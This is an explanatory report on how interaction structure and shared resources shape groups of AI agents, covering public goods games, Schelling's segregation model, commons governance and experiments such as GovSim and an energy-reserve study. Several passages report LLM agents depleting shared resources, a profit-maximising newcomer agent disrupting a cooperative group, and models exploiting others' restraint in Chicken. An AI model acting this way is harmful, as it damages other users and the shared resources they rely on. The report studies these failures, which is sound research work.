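# How interaction structure and shared resources shape the behaviour of groups of AI agents

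## What counts as structure and what counts as an agent's goal

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act in the same setting and affect one another. The agents may work for one owner or for thousands, and they do not have to exchange messages. Such a group can produce results that nobody asked any of its members for. The cause may lie in the agents, in the setting they share, or in how the two interact.

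Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe an everyday case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, depend on one online service. The service limits the rate of requests it accepts through its API, the interface other programs use to reach it. Each assistant can send as many requests as its user's task demands, or hold back so that the service stays available. If too many send freely, the service throttles the traffic and everyone waits longer. The assistants do not know who the others are and have no channel for agreeing on a norm. They make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so a user gives a general instruction and the assistant acts on it.

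Suppose the service becomes slow, though no user wanted that and no assistant aimed for it. One engineer might blame the rate limit, and another might blame the assistants for putting their own users first. To settle the disagreement, they first need some vocabulary, and then a way to tell which features belong to the setting and which belong to the agents.

### Agents, games and graphs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that observes, chooses actions and affects its surroundings, and in this report it usually has a language model at its core. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and outside information. The loop runs the model repeatedly, so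 that it perceives, reasons, acts, takes in feedback and updates its working state. For example, an assistant that sends a request, reads an error message and tries again has run the loop twice.

Game theorists use the word "agent" more loosely, to mean any entity that selects actions according to a strategy, and Willis and colleagues do the same. A counter on a board can be an agent in this sense if it moves by a rule.

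Feng and colleagues describe a whole system as a team of agents, the resources they share, an outside environment, the mechanisms by which they coordinate, and a state that changes over time. They focus on teams that pursue a shared objective. The assistants in the example have no shared objective, and the mechanism that connects them is just a queue.

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives every player a number, the payoff, for each combination of actions. Willis and colleagues use the public goods game, among other games. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it to a common fund or keeps it. The fund is multiplied by k and divided equally among all n players, including those who did not contribute. With n_c contributors, a player's payoff is k × n_c / n, plus 1 if that player kept its unit. Holding back on a shared service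 resembles contributing, because the assistant gives up some speed and everyone shares the availability.

With four players and k = 2, the payoffs to one player are these:

| Others who contribute | Payoff if it contributes | Payoff if it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping pays half a unit more in every row. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can raise its own payoff by switching alone, and this game has only one: everybody keeps. Welfare, the sum of all payoffs, is then 4. If everybody contributed it would be 8. (Welfare in this sense has nothing to do with wellbeing, a point that Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also make about their own use of the word.)

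The gap comes from an externality, an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own payoff does not include. Here, a contribution gives each of the other three players half a unit, which the contributor's payoff does not count. A game is a social dilemma when each agent gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off if all take it. The public goods game is a social dilemma whenever k is between 1 and n.

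Some games have several equilibria. In another of the games, the collective risk dilemma, every player receives k if at least m players contribute and nothing from the group otherwise. A player that does not contribute again keeps its unit. Suppose there are four players, m = 2 and k = 2. If exactly two contribute, neither gains by stopping, because the benefit would vanish, and neither of the others gains by starting. This is an equilibrium with a welfare of 10. If nobody contributes, a lone contributor would lose its unit for nothing, so this is also an equilibrium, with a welfare of 4. The rules and the players' self-interest do not determine which of the two will occur.

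A graph represents agents as nodes and the links between pairs of them as edges. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. The same group usually has several graphs. An interaction network has an edge wherever one agent's actions directly affect another, an information network shows who can observe whose past actions, and a communication graph shows who can send messages to whom. The shape of a communication graph is called its topology. If a hundred assistants share the rate-limited service, each has a degree of 99 in the interaction network and zero in the communication graph. They also observe little of one another's actions. In the games of Willis and colleagues, players learn only how many others cooperated in the last round, not which ones.

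Shared resources can run short through depletion or congestion. A common-pool resource, such as the fish in a lake, is a stock that anyone can draw on, and each use leaves less for the others. Congestion is the loss that occurs when more agents use something at once than it can serve, and it can end as soon as some of them leave. The capacity ratio, C/N, is the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the total number of agents.

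### Replacing the agents, replacing the setting

An agent's objective, or goal, is what people have instructed, trained or rewarded it to achieve. Its disposition is how it tends to act in practice, including habits that aren't part of its objective. For example, an assistant whose objective is to answer its user quickly may also have a habit of resending any request that takes longer than two seconds. Structure is what stays the same when different agents replace the current ones: who meets, sees and messages whom, what they share and how much of it there is, and the rules that determine the results of their actions.

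Two tests can classify most features as either structure or part of an agent's goal. An agent swap keeps the setting and replaces the agents. For example, we could keep the rate limit and the number of assistants the same but use assistants that care about all users equally. If the slowdown goes away, the old assistants' objectives contributed to it. A setting swap keeps the same models and instructions but changes the setting, for example by doubling the limit. If the slowdown goes away, the structure contributed to it. Sometimes either swap would remove the slowdown, and then it makes little sense to ask whether the objectives or the structure was the real cause.

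The setting swap also helps to separate an agent's dispositions from its objectives. An agent should change its actions when different ones serve its objective, but a habit persists even where it no longer helps. If the assistant keeps resending after the operator has changed the service so that every duplicate lengthens its own user's wait, the resending is a disposition. So is following the majority even where it is plainly wrong. Coupling is the general term for how strongly one agent's choice depends on what others did or said. The distinction between dispositions and objectives matters in practice because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, the critical feature of some multi-agent risks is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability, and their objectives are secondary.

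In the philosophy of social science, one example of structural explanation comes from Alan Garfinkel's 1981 work, quoted in the handout *Social Explanation and Social Structure*. A teacher announces that the class will be graded on a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. An explanation that looks only at the individual would cite the quality of Mary's work. *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation* (2019), a comment on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account, contrasts this with an explanation that cites the structure in which the individual is embedded, here the curve. If fifty other students took the class, there would still be exactly one A, though the student in Mary's seat would probably not get it.

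One can now say exactly what "determined by structure" would mean. Write O(S, A) for the outcome when agents A act within structure S. The structure determines the outcome if O(S, A) is the same for every A. In other words, the outcome survives every replacement of the agents. (Where chance plays a part, "the same" means the same probabilities.)

This condition is very demanding. Even the slowdown in the opening case fails it, because agents that never send a request will not slow down any service. The effects that meet it are mostly matters of arithmetic. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). If black patients occupy one-sixth of the beds in a hospital with four beds to a room, at least 40% of the white patients will be in all-white rooms. Suppose there are 24 beds in six rooms, with four black patients and twenty white ones. At most four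 rooms can be mixed, so whatever anyone wants, at least two rooms are all white, and those two hold eight of the twenty white patients.

Most claims about structure are therefore weaker, and reasonably so. Hammond and colleagues sort failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives, then list risk factors, such as network effects, that they call "largely independent of the agents' precise incentives". In the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that is not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of it. He counts wars and economies among the obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such processes better than particular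 agents do.

A claim that uses "largely" or "not particularly" allows exceptions, so it means little unless it specifies the range of agents it covers and how finely it describes the outcome. For example, "one student gets an A" can remain true after a swap that makes "Mary gets an A" false.

### Cases that are hard to classify

The rule that pays a player k × n_c / n, plus 1 if it keeps its unit, is structure. The player's desire to maximise its own payoff is an objective, although the textbook phrase "the equilibrium of the game" tends to hide this. Suppose each of the four players wants the highest total welfare instead. A contribution costs one unit and returns two to the group, so all four contribute under the same payoff rule. Willis and colleagues keep the games fixed and ask for strategies under either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" attitude. Any prediction from a payoff table therefore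 depends on an assumption about what the players want as well as on the structure.

If a developer trains agents on the payoffs they earn in a game, the payoff rule, which is part of the structure, shapes the agents' goals, and after enough training the rule and the goals may coincide. Swapping in an agent trained elsewhere would still separate the two at any given moment, because the newcomer would face the same rule with a different goal.

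A system prompt is standing text that an operator places ahead of everything else the model reads. A prompt that tells every assistant to put its user first sets an objective, and it is still an objective, not structure, when a hundred assistants receive it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric objectives, as when two agents each want the same prize and only one can win it, from identical preferences over outcomes. "Put your user first" is a symmetric objective, so it makes the assistants compete rather than giving them a common goal.

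Other lines in the same prompt are classified differently. "The service accepts 600 requests a minute" describes the structure. "Send no more than ten requests a minute" is harder to classify. If the service enforces the cap, the cap is structure, because it would also apply to any replacement agent. If the cap appears only in the prompt, compliance depends on the agent, and an agent with a different prompt would not have the cap. A platform that inserts the prompt into every agent that joins is an intermediate case. The practice of inserting the prompt is structure, but the goal it gives the agents is still an objective.

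**A shared base model.** Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances. Many agents in a group may then have the same underlying model. The habits that come with the model are dispositions, since they go away when the model is replaced. But the fact that all the agents have the same habits is a property of the group, which inspecting a single agent would not reveal. This uniformity matters because copies may fail together. Replacing every copy with copies of another model would change the habits but keep the uniformity, while replacing them with a mixture of models would remove the uniformity as well.

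Feng and colleagues list the model both as a part of each agent, its foundation model, and as one of the shared resources, under "model services". If the company that hosts the model has an outage, the agents lose a shared resource, so the outage counts as a matter of structure.

**A convention the group has formed** is a shared choice that persists because others make it, not because it is better. Hammond and colleagues observe that driving on either side of the road is safe as long as everyone uses the same side. A newcomer who replaces one driver in a country that drives on the left will soon drive on the left too. If the drivers are replaced one by one over fifty years, the convention will probably outlast all of them. If they are all replaced overnight with people who have never seen a road, the convention will disappear, and the new drivers may settle on either side.

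A convention looks like part of the structure to each newcomer, although it is a product of the group's own past. It is best treated as a state the group has reached, rather than as structure or as an agent's goal. It can become structure if somebody writes it into the traffic code or, for software agents, into the access rules of a shared tool. Conventions also show that "every replacement of the agents" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the agents leave one at a time or all at once.

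### Schelling's segregation model

Schelling's article is best known for a model in which individuals with mild preferences end up in sharply separated groups. He had presented an earlier version in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Models of Segregation* (1969). In the simplest form, which needs only pencil and paper, Schelling converted a column of random digits into a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros, using one symbol for odd digits and the other for even. Each symbol stands for a person, whose neighbourhood is the four nearest people on each side. Everybody wants at least four of those eight neighbours to be of their own kind. Anyone who doesn't have that many moves to the nearest point on the line where they would, squeezing in between the people already there. Dissatisfied people move in turn from left to right, and nobody tries to foresee what the others will do.

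At the start 26 people were discontented, twelve stars and fourteen zeros. Their moves satisfied most of them but upset some who had been content, because a like neighbour had left or an unlike one had arrived. Eight people were newly discontented after the first round, and nobody was discontented after the second. The line then consisted of six solid blocks, with 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6 members. People had asked for only half their neighbours to be of their own kind, but 81.5% were, and thirty of the seventy people had no neighbour of the other kind.

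None of the stars or zeros had sought these blocks, and their demands didn't require them. A line on which stars and zeros alternate, singly or in pairs, would have satisfied everybody. The blocks formed because each move also changes the neighbourhoods of others. When a star joins other stars, it raises the share of stars around them, which keeps them there. It also lowers the share in the place it leaves, which may drive out another star.

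The result was much the same on a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty. Each piece's goal was to have at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares be of its own type. In one run, the average share of like neighbours rose from 53% to about five-sixths for the zeros and from 46% to about four-fifths for the stars.

Changing the agents' preferences shows that structure only partly determines the segregation in Schelling's model. If people are indifferent to who lives next to them, nobody moves and the random pattern stays. When agents wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they wanted half, the ratio rose above four to one. When they wanted at least three but at most six like neighbours out of eight, the minority tended to spread out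 in lines instead of clumping. Stronger demands do not always separate people further. In a simulation that Brian Hayes described in American Scientist (2013), agents with very high demands kept moving without settling, and the colours stayed well mixed. When agents live along a line, according to the LSE mathematics blog, segregation jumps once the demand passes a certain threshold, falls as the demand rises further towards one half, and becomes complete above one half.

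Yet segregation survives some surprising changes to what the agents want. Schelling tried pieces that wanted three like neighbours in the eight surrounding squares and did not care who held the other five. They ended up with just over 75% like neighbours, about as separated as pieces that had demanded half. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every agent a strict preference for perfect integration, and segregation still followed when each agent moved to the best place open to it. They wrote that such moves "will" lead to segregation in the working paper, but "may" in the later published version. Schelling's own runs with integrationist pieces cannot rule this out, since he worked only a few by hand and called them tentative. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, agents even prefer to be in the minority, and they still tend to segregate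 as long as they care about the make-up of their wider community. Schelling warned against inferring motives from the pattern because quite different preferences can produce the same one.

The setting also affects how much people segregate. Schelling notes that if a neighbourhood covers a long enough stretch of the line, people who are content with an even mix already have one and have no reason to move. Chance clusters in a random line leave people dissatisfied only if neighbourhoods are short. When he cut the neighbourhood from four people on either side to three, with the demand still at half, the typical block shrank from about twelve members to seven or eight. On the board, however, he found that a larger neighbourhood weakened the tendency to segregate, at least for moderate demands and nearly equal numbers. Pancs and Vriend argue that the line and the board are qualitatively different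 models.

The neighbourhood rule is hard to classify. Schelling imposes one rule on everybody, so it is part of the setting. If each person instead decides how close someone must live to count as a neighbour, the size of the neighbourhood is one of that person's preferences, and replacing the residents could change it.

Schelling's model does not explain how American cities became segregated. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as practised in America. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he acknowledged that his own subject might rank third behind those two in importance for civil rights and social equity.

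## Shared resources that can be used up

When agents draw on a common-pool resource, each withdrawal changes how much everyone can take later (use is rival), and new users are hard to keep out (access is open). Many common-pool resources regrow at a rate that depends on how much the users leave. Overuse therefore reduces the later supply by both the units taken and the growth those units would have produced.

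A lake that has lost its fish may never recover, but some shared resources are replenished on a schedule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits that resets every day. If the agents use up the pool by noon, they lose an afternoon of work, but they start the next day with a full pool.

### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

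The best-known argument that users will ruin an open resource comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's article *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone who uses the pasture. As long as the herder's share of the damage is smaller than the proceeds, adding the animal is profitable. The same is true for every other herder, so the herds grow until the pasture fails.

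Hardin's herders cannot exclude anyone, make agreements or punish one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described users who could do these things, and who often kept fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems going under rules they had made themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the arrangements that made this possible, including monitoring and graduated sanctions, which are mild for a first offence and heavier for later ones. Ostrom's account does not contradict Hardin's reasoning about the pasture he described, but she denied that such a pasture is typical.

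Herders may also preserve a pasture without any rules, because a herder who expects to use it for thirty more years loses a great deal by ruining it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount economic models in which self-interested users deplete a shared resource if they are impatient enough, but can preserve it if they value future harvests enough. Hardin's conclusion therefore depends on how much the herders value the future, as well as on the pasture being open to all.

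### The arithmetic of a shared stock

Willis and colleagues use a simple common-pool game. In each round, each of n agents either restrains itself and takes S/(2n), where S is the current stock, or harvests intensively and takes S/n. If S′ remains after the harvest, the stock in the next round is S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to k, the most the resource can hold. They set k at four times the number of agents, so four agents start with a stock of 16. In the first round, a restrained agent takes 2 and an intensive one takes 4.

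| Intensive users | Total harvest | Stock left | Stock in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If all four agents hold back, the 8 units they leave grow back to 16. If one harvests intensively, 6 units remain, and the regrowth of 2 × 6 × (1 − 6/16) = 7.5 brings the stock to only 13.5. If all four harvest intensively, nothing remains to regrow, so no agent can harvest in later rounds.

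The same equations quantify Hardin's argument. If one agent harvests intensively for a single round and everybody is restrained from then on, that agent gains 2 units at once. The stock takes several rounds to recover, which reduces each of the four agents' later harvests by about 0.7 units. The intensive user still comes out 1.3 units ahead, but the group loses 2.8 units in later harvests, more than the 2 units that agent gained. If the agent harvests intensively in all 20 rounds and the other three never react, it collects about 46 units, compared with 40 if it had held back. Each of the others gets about 23 instead of 40.

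The temptation is greater in larger groups. With 64 agents and a stock of 256, one intensive round still gains an agent 2 units, and its later harvests shrink by only about 0.03 in total. The group as a whole loses about 2.04 units, only slightly more than the agent gains, so one agent's overuse does almost no harm. However, if all 64 agents harvest intensively in the same round, they destroy the resource.

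### Hundreds of strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues tested three smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, on this game and on the public goods game and collective risk dilemma described earlier. Each model wrote a strategy in plain language and translated it into code, which then played the game. A typical strategy, which Claude wrote for the public goods game, contributes in the first round and then whenever at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round. If fewer did, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps to 25%.

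The prompts asked for one of two attitudes. Collective prompts used the word altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and Selfish prompts used individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game, 9,216 in all. Running code costs far less than calling a model in every round, so the researchers could form groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents.

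To see how the models had interpreted the prompts, Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the common-pool game, the Collective strategies chose restraint 67% of the time when written by GPT, 51% when written by Claude and 33% when written by Gemini. The Selfish strategies did so 15%, 28% and 12% of the time, respectively. In this game, the strategies that all three models wrote for the word "collective" itself were more like the Selfish strategies than like those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

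The researchers then mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in varying proportions. They measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In the common-pool game with four agents and 20 rounds, the worst total is 16 units, which results when all the agents take everything at once. The best is 168 units, which results when they all hold back for 19 rounds and harvest the whole stock in the last round.

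Welfare fell in every game as the Selfish share grew, but where and how far it fell depended on the model. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies did reasonably well even when all of them were Selfish, largely because many contributed in the first round. Welfare collapsed for Claude's and GPT's strategies once the Collective share dropped to around 40%, and groups with a majority of Selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result. In the collective risk dilemma, where the ideal is for exactly half the group to contribute, Claude's strategies needed a Collective share of about 40% for high welfare, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Groups of only Collective strategies contributed more than was useful.

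In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture of prompts. In groups of 64, even all-Collective groups reached only about half of the possible welfare. A developer who tested Gemini's strategies only in groups of four would have missed this problem. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups achieved high welfare at every size. All three models had the same game structure and instruction, so the difference comes from what each model treated as a considerate strategy.

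Users can also copy other people's assistants if those do better. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the assistants played in random groups, and each user then compared results with one other user. The higher the other user's payoff, the more likely the first user was to copy their model and attitude. Occasionally, a user switched at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations each and averaged the last 100 generations of each run.

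| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the common-pool game, the same population of users following the same imitation rule reached 91% of the possible welfare in groups of 4 and 15% in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how groups form. Some groups of 4 happen to consist entirely of Collective agents, which earn so much that other users switch to Collective agents too. This hardly ever happens in groups of 64, so nearly every Collective agent plays alongside Selfish agents that earn more than it does, and its user learns to switch to a Selfish one.

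However, in groups of four, 43% of users ended up with Gemini and a Collective prompt, and 41% with Gemini and a Selfish one. Imitation had led most users to Gemini, whose strategies cope with small groups under either prompt, so the 91% is not mainly due to the Collective prompt.

The simulated users care only about payoffs, so they have no brand loyalty and can switch without penalty. Willis and colleagues therefore use the results to show where imitation pushes a population, and don't claim to predict how soon any real population would get there. When they varied the strength of imitation, the exact shares changed, but large groups still carried the greater risk.

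### Agents that talk: GovSim

Earlier experiments were limited to small groups because language models chose every move. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the five agents can each catch ten tons a month indefinitely. If the stock drops below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

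Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. These models are now old and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, so the experiments on why groups failed are now more useful than the scores.

When the researchers removed the monthly discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the discussions, the agents had agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level. The groups' success depended heavily on these limits, because no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time when asked on its own how much to take.

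Piatti and colleagues also added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Average survival rose by four months. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" The sentence also includes the sustainable amount, which the models often failed to work out, so the improvement may come more from having that number than from moral reasoning.

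In another test, a newcomer that aimed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total harvest nearly halved. In one of the better runs, the newcomer made a large catch at first, but the others then persuaded it to take less.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per set-up and found that the same models passed and failed as in the original study. DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included, caught almost the maximum for 12 months without any help. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the universalization sentence, but lasted all 12 months with it. The sentence did not help the two Llama-2 models.

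Their mixed groups change almost nothing except which models take part. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini kept the lake going for 12 months in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-minis, one run of three lasted that long, and with two and three, the lake was empty after a month. GPT-4o-mini changed its behaviour when the others explained the problem, but the agents first talk after the first harvest. If three of the five overfish in that month, the lake is empty before they can talk. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which managed the lake perfectly among themselves, lasted less than four months on average in a group with one GPT-4o-mini.

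Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game, so that housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their house unlivable. They consider the two versions mathematically equivalent, yet almost every model that had failed with fish succeeded with rubbish. Some groups also discussed a rota, which never happened in the fishing game. The researchers suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, and that they learned to take turns from text about household chores.

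### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues test the patience argument on newer models in their energy-reserve study. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each manage a household that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. The researchers prompt each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They also warn that heavy use of the shared reserve can reduce what the whole group has later, but they never tell the agents to protect the reserve or cooperate. The agents can see the level of the reserve, but they cannot communicate or see what the others took.

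Each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more at night than it produces by day, so the four together need 11 kWh. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, so that the most the reserve could replace in one round was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. A household can take less by switching off flexible appliances. In the scarcest setting, the group has to save or contribute only about 1.8 kWh a round, which is less than half a kWh of each household's nightly demand of 10 kWh.

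All three models preserved the reserve when its peak regrowth covered their demand and drained it when it didn't. In the scarcest setting, the agents practically emptied the reserve before the end of the 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. This protected households' supply early on, but they later had to buy electricity from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases fell in the second half of the run.

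Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what self-interested agents would do if each chose the best policy for itself, given the others' policies. When each round counted for 95% as much as the one before it, the computed agents preserved the reserve in every setting. At 90%, they drained it under scarcity about as badly as the language models did. The language models thus behaved like impatient agents, but poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth could produce the same behaviour. The calculation is approximate because it covers only policies that take constant fractions and assumes that the game never ends.

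Both swaps described earlier changed the result: scarcity put the reserve at risk, and whether the agents depleted it depended on their dispositions. Speeding up regrowth, a setting swap, saved the reserve with the same agents and prompt. Giving the model more room to reason, a change in the agents, cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, measured from the level at which regrowth is fastest. It made no clear difference for GPT and Grok.

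### Adding rules

Agreements are the mildest kind of rule. They were useful in GovSim, where the agents at the lake often agreed on a quota, such as ten tons each, but nothing stopped an agent from exceeding it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that when agents belong to different organisations, the shared system has to enforce the limits, because no organisation can protect a shared resource through its own agents' prompts. If one organisation instructs its agents to respect the resource, agents without that instruction will take more.

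**Sanctions** are harder to get from the agents themselves. Punishing an overuser lowers the punisher's own payoff, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. An agent that looks only at its own payoff will therefore leave the punishing to others, just as it would leave others to conserve the resource. In 2025 Piedrahita and colleagues tested sanctioning institutions in SanctSim, a public-goods experiment. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models built for step-by-step reasoning contributed less often and opted out of punishment that reduced the punisher's payoff, and both they and the group ended up with lower payoffs. In GovSim, where agents could punish one another only by scolding, excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of what they said.

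**Hard limits** don't require agents to punish each other, because the system enforces them. If the system in Willis and colleagues' game refused any request above the restrained share, the stock would stay at 16 whatever the agents requested, so the structure would determine its survival in the strict sense defined earlier. But the limit has to be set correctly. In the scarcest version of the energy reserve, the four households could take about 2.3 kWh each from a healthy, half-full reserve without shrinking it. A limit of 2.75 kWh, which seems fair because each household is short by that amount, would slowly empty it. A quota per agent also fails if one user can start ten agents and collect ten quotas.

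**Coordination procedures** change what agents know about one another without limiting what they can take. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (2026), an article for the MIT Media Lab by MIT doctoral researcher Ayush Chopra, describes a test using Fishbanks, a game in which six companies fish the same ocean and decide each round how many boats to send out. John Sterman of MIT ran the game with human teams for over thirty years, and they typically wiped out the fish within five or six rounds. In the new version, six identical AI agents tried to maximise their catch over 35 rounds.

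In one setting, the agents shared their decisions and reasoning with their neighbours. In the other, they used the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which each agent also states how its behaviour would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might say that it will fish cautiously if others do too. Software running alongside each agent combines its neighbours' statements and passes the result on before the next decision. The protocol has no central controller and does not require agents to keep promises.

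Both groups drove the fish from about 2,500 to below 200 in the first few rounds. With ordinary sharing, the agents then held back at different times, so whenever the fish began to recover, some agent caught them, and the population ended at 29. With the protocol, the agents held back at the same time and the fish recovered to 701. These agents also caught more in total, 4,480 fish compared with 3,454. Chopra takes this as evidence that better interaction matters more than better reasoning. Independent replication would make the result more convincing, since he belongs to the team that developed the protocol and his article does not state how many runs produced the figures. The protocol also did not prevent the first crash, so it would not have saved the fish in a game like GovSim, where a collapsed stock never regrows.

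In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of arrangements in single-round games for two players. They gave six models 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, and added a description of one of five mechanisms to each prompt: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, side payments, or a trusted mediator who advises both players. Without any mechanism, the models chose the best action for the pair 62% of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, and the contract without penalties raised it by only 3.

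Some of the mechanisms made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other. Each would like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. The models crashed in 6% of games without any mechanism, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models often went straight once they learned that the other side would swerve. Agents that share a resource may likewise take more when they learn that others are holding back.

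In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose combining such measures in a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe and which actions are penalised. They doubt that training and prompts can guarantee compliance, so they want to change the agents' surroundings to make it each agent's best option. Their case is theoretical. The results on sanctions and on Chicken suggest that designers would have to test each rule on the agents it is meant to govern, since the agents may decline to enforce it or exploit the restraint it produces.

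### Do simple games exaggerate collapse?

These experiments may overstate how likely agents are to use up a shared resource. The agents in Willis and colleagues' games have only two actions, and they cannot talk, recognise one another or rewrite their strategies during play. Real users of a shared resource usually have more ways to avoid using it up. An assistant that shares a server with others has also probably not received a specification that labels its options "Cooperate" and "Defect".

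The way a game is presented affects how models play it. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. When Cobben and colleagues presented it as a realistic story, both players cooperated in 47% of cases. When they removed the story and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Willis and colleagues also gave their models a bare specification, so their figures probably overstate how selfishly the same models would act in a realistic setting. Similarly, most of the groups that had failed at the lake succeeded in the rubbish scenario, where only the story was different.

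This objection applies less to comparisons within an experiment. The models in the imitation runs were given the same kind of specification in groups of 4 and 64, so its wording cannot explain the fall from 91% to 15%. In the energy study, the same prompt led to no depletion when the reserve regrew quickly enough, so the format does not push agents to deplete the reserve. That study also gave the agents a realistic role and a range of choices, and they still emptied the reserve under scarcity.

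A simple experiment can also make collapse look less likely than it is. In laboratory studies cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, people took more when they were unsure how much was left and when group members differed from one another. Neither condition applied in the energy study, where every agent could read the exact level of the reserve and all four households were identical. Agents from different companies that share a real resource would have neither advantage. In the experiments of Cobben and colleagues, the share of choices that were best for the pair was 6 points lower on average when two different models met than when a model played against itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

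## Shared resources with a limit on simultaneous use

Congestion, unlike depletion, does not reduce what is available in the next round, so agents only have to avoid all using the resource at the same time. This is difficult if they all choose in the same way.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers share one wireless channel. If too many transmit at once, an urgent alert may arrive late. The channel might have had room for every message if the devices had sent them at different times.

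### The El Farol problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard version of this problem in 1994. The El Farol bar in Santa Fe played Irish music on Thursdays, and the evening was pleasant unless the bar was too full. Suppose each of 100 people wants to go if at most 60 attend, and would otherwise rather stay at home. They know how many came in earlier weeks, but they must decide without consulting one another.

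If all 100 people use the same forecast, they all go to the bar when it predicts 60 visitors or fewer, and none go when it predicts more. No shared forecast can therefore come true, and a better forecasting method does not help if everybody adopts it.

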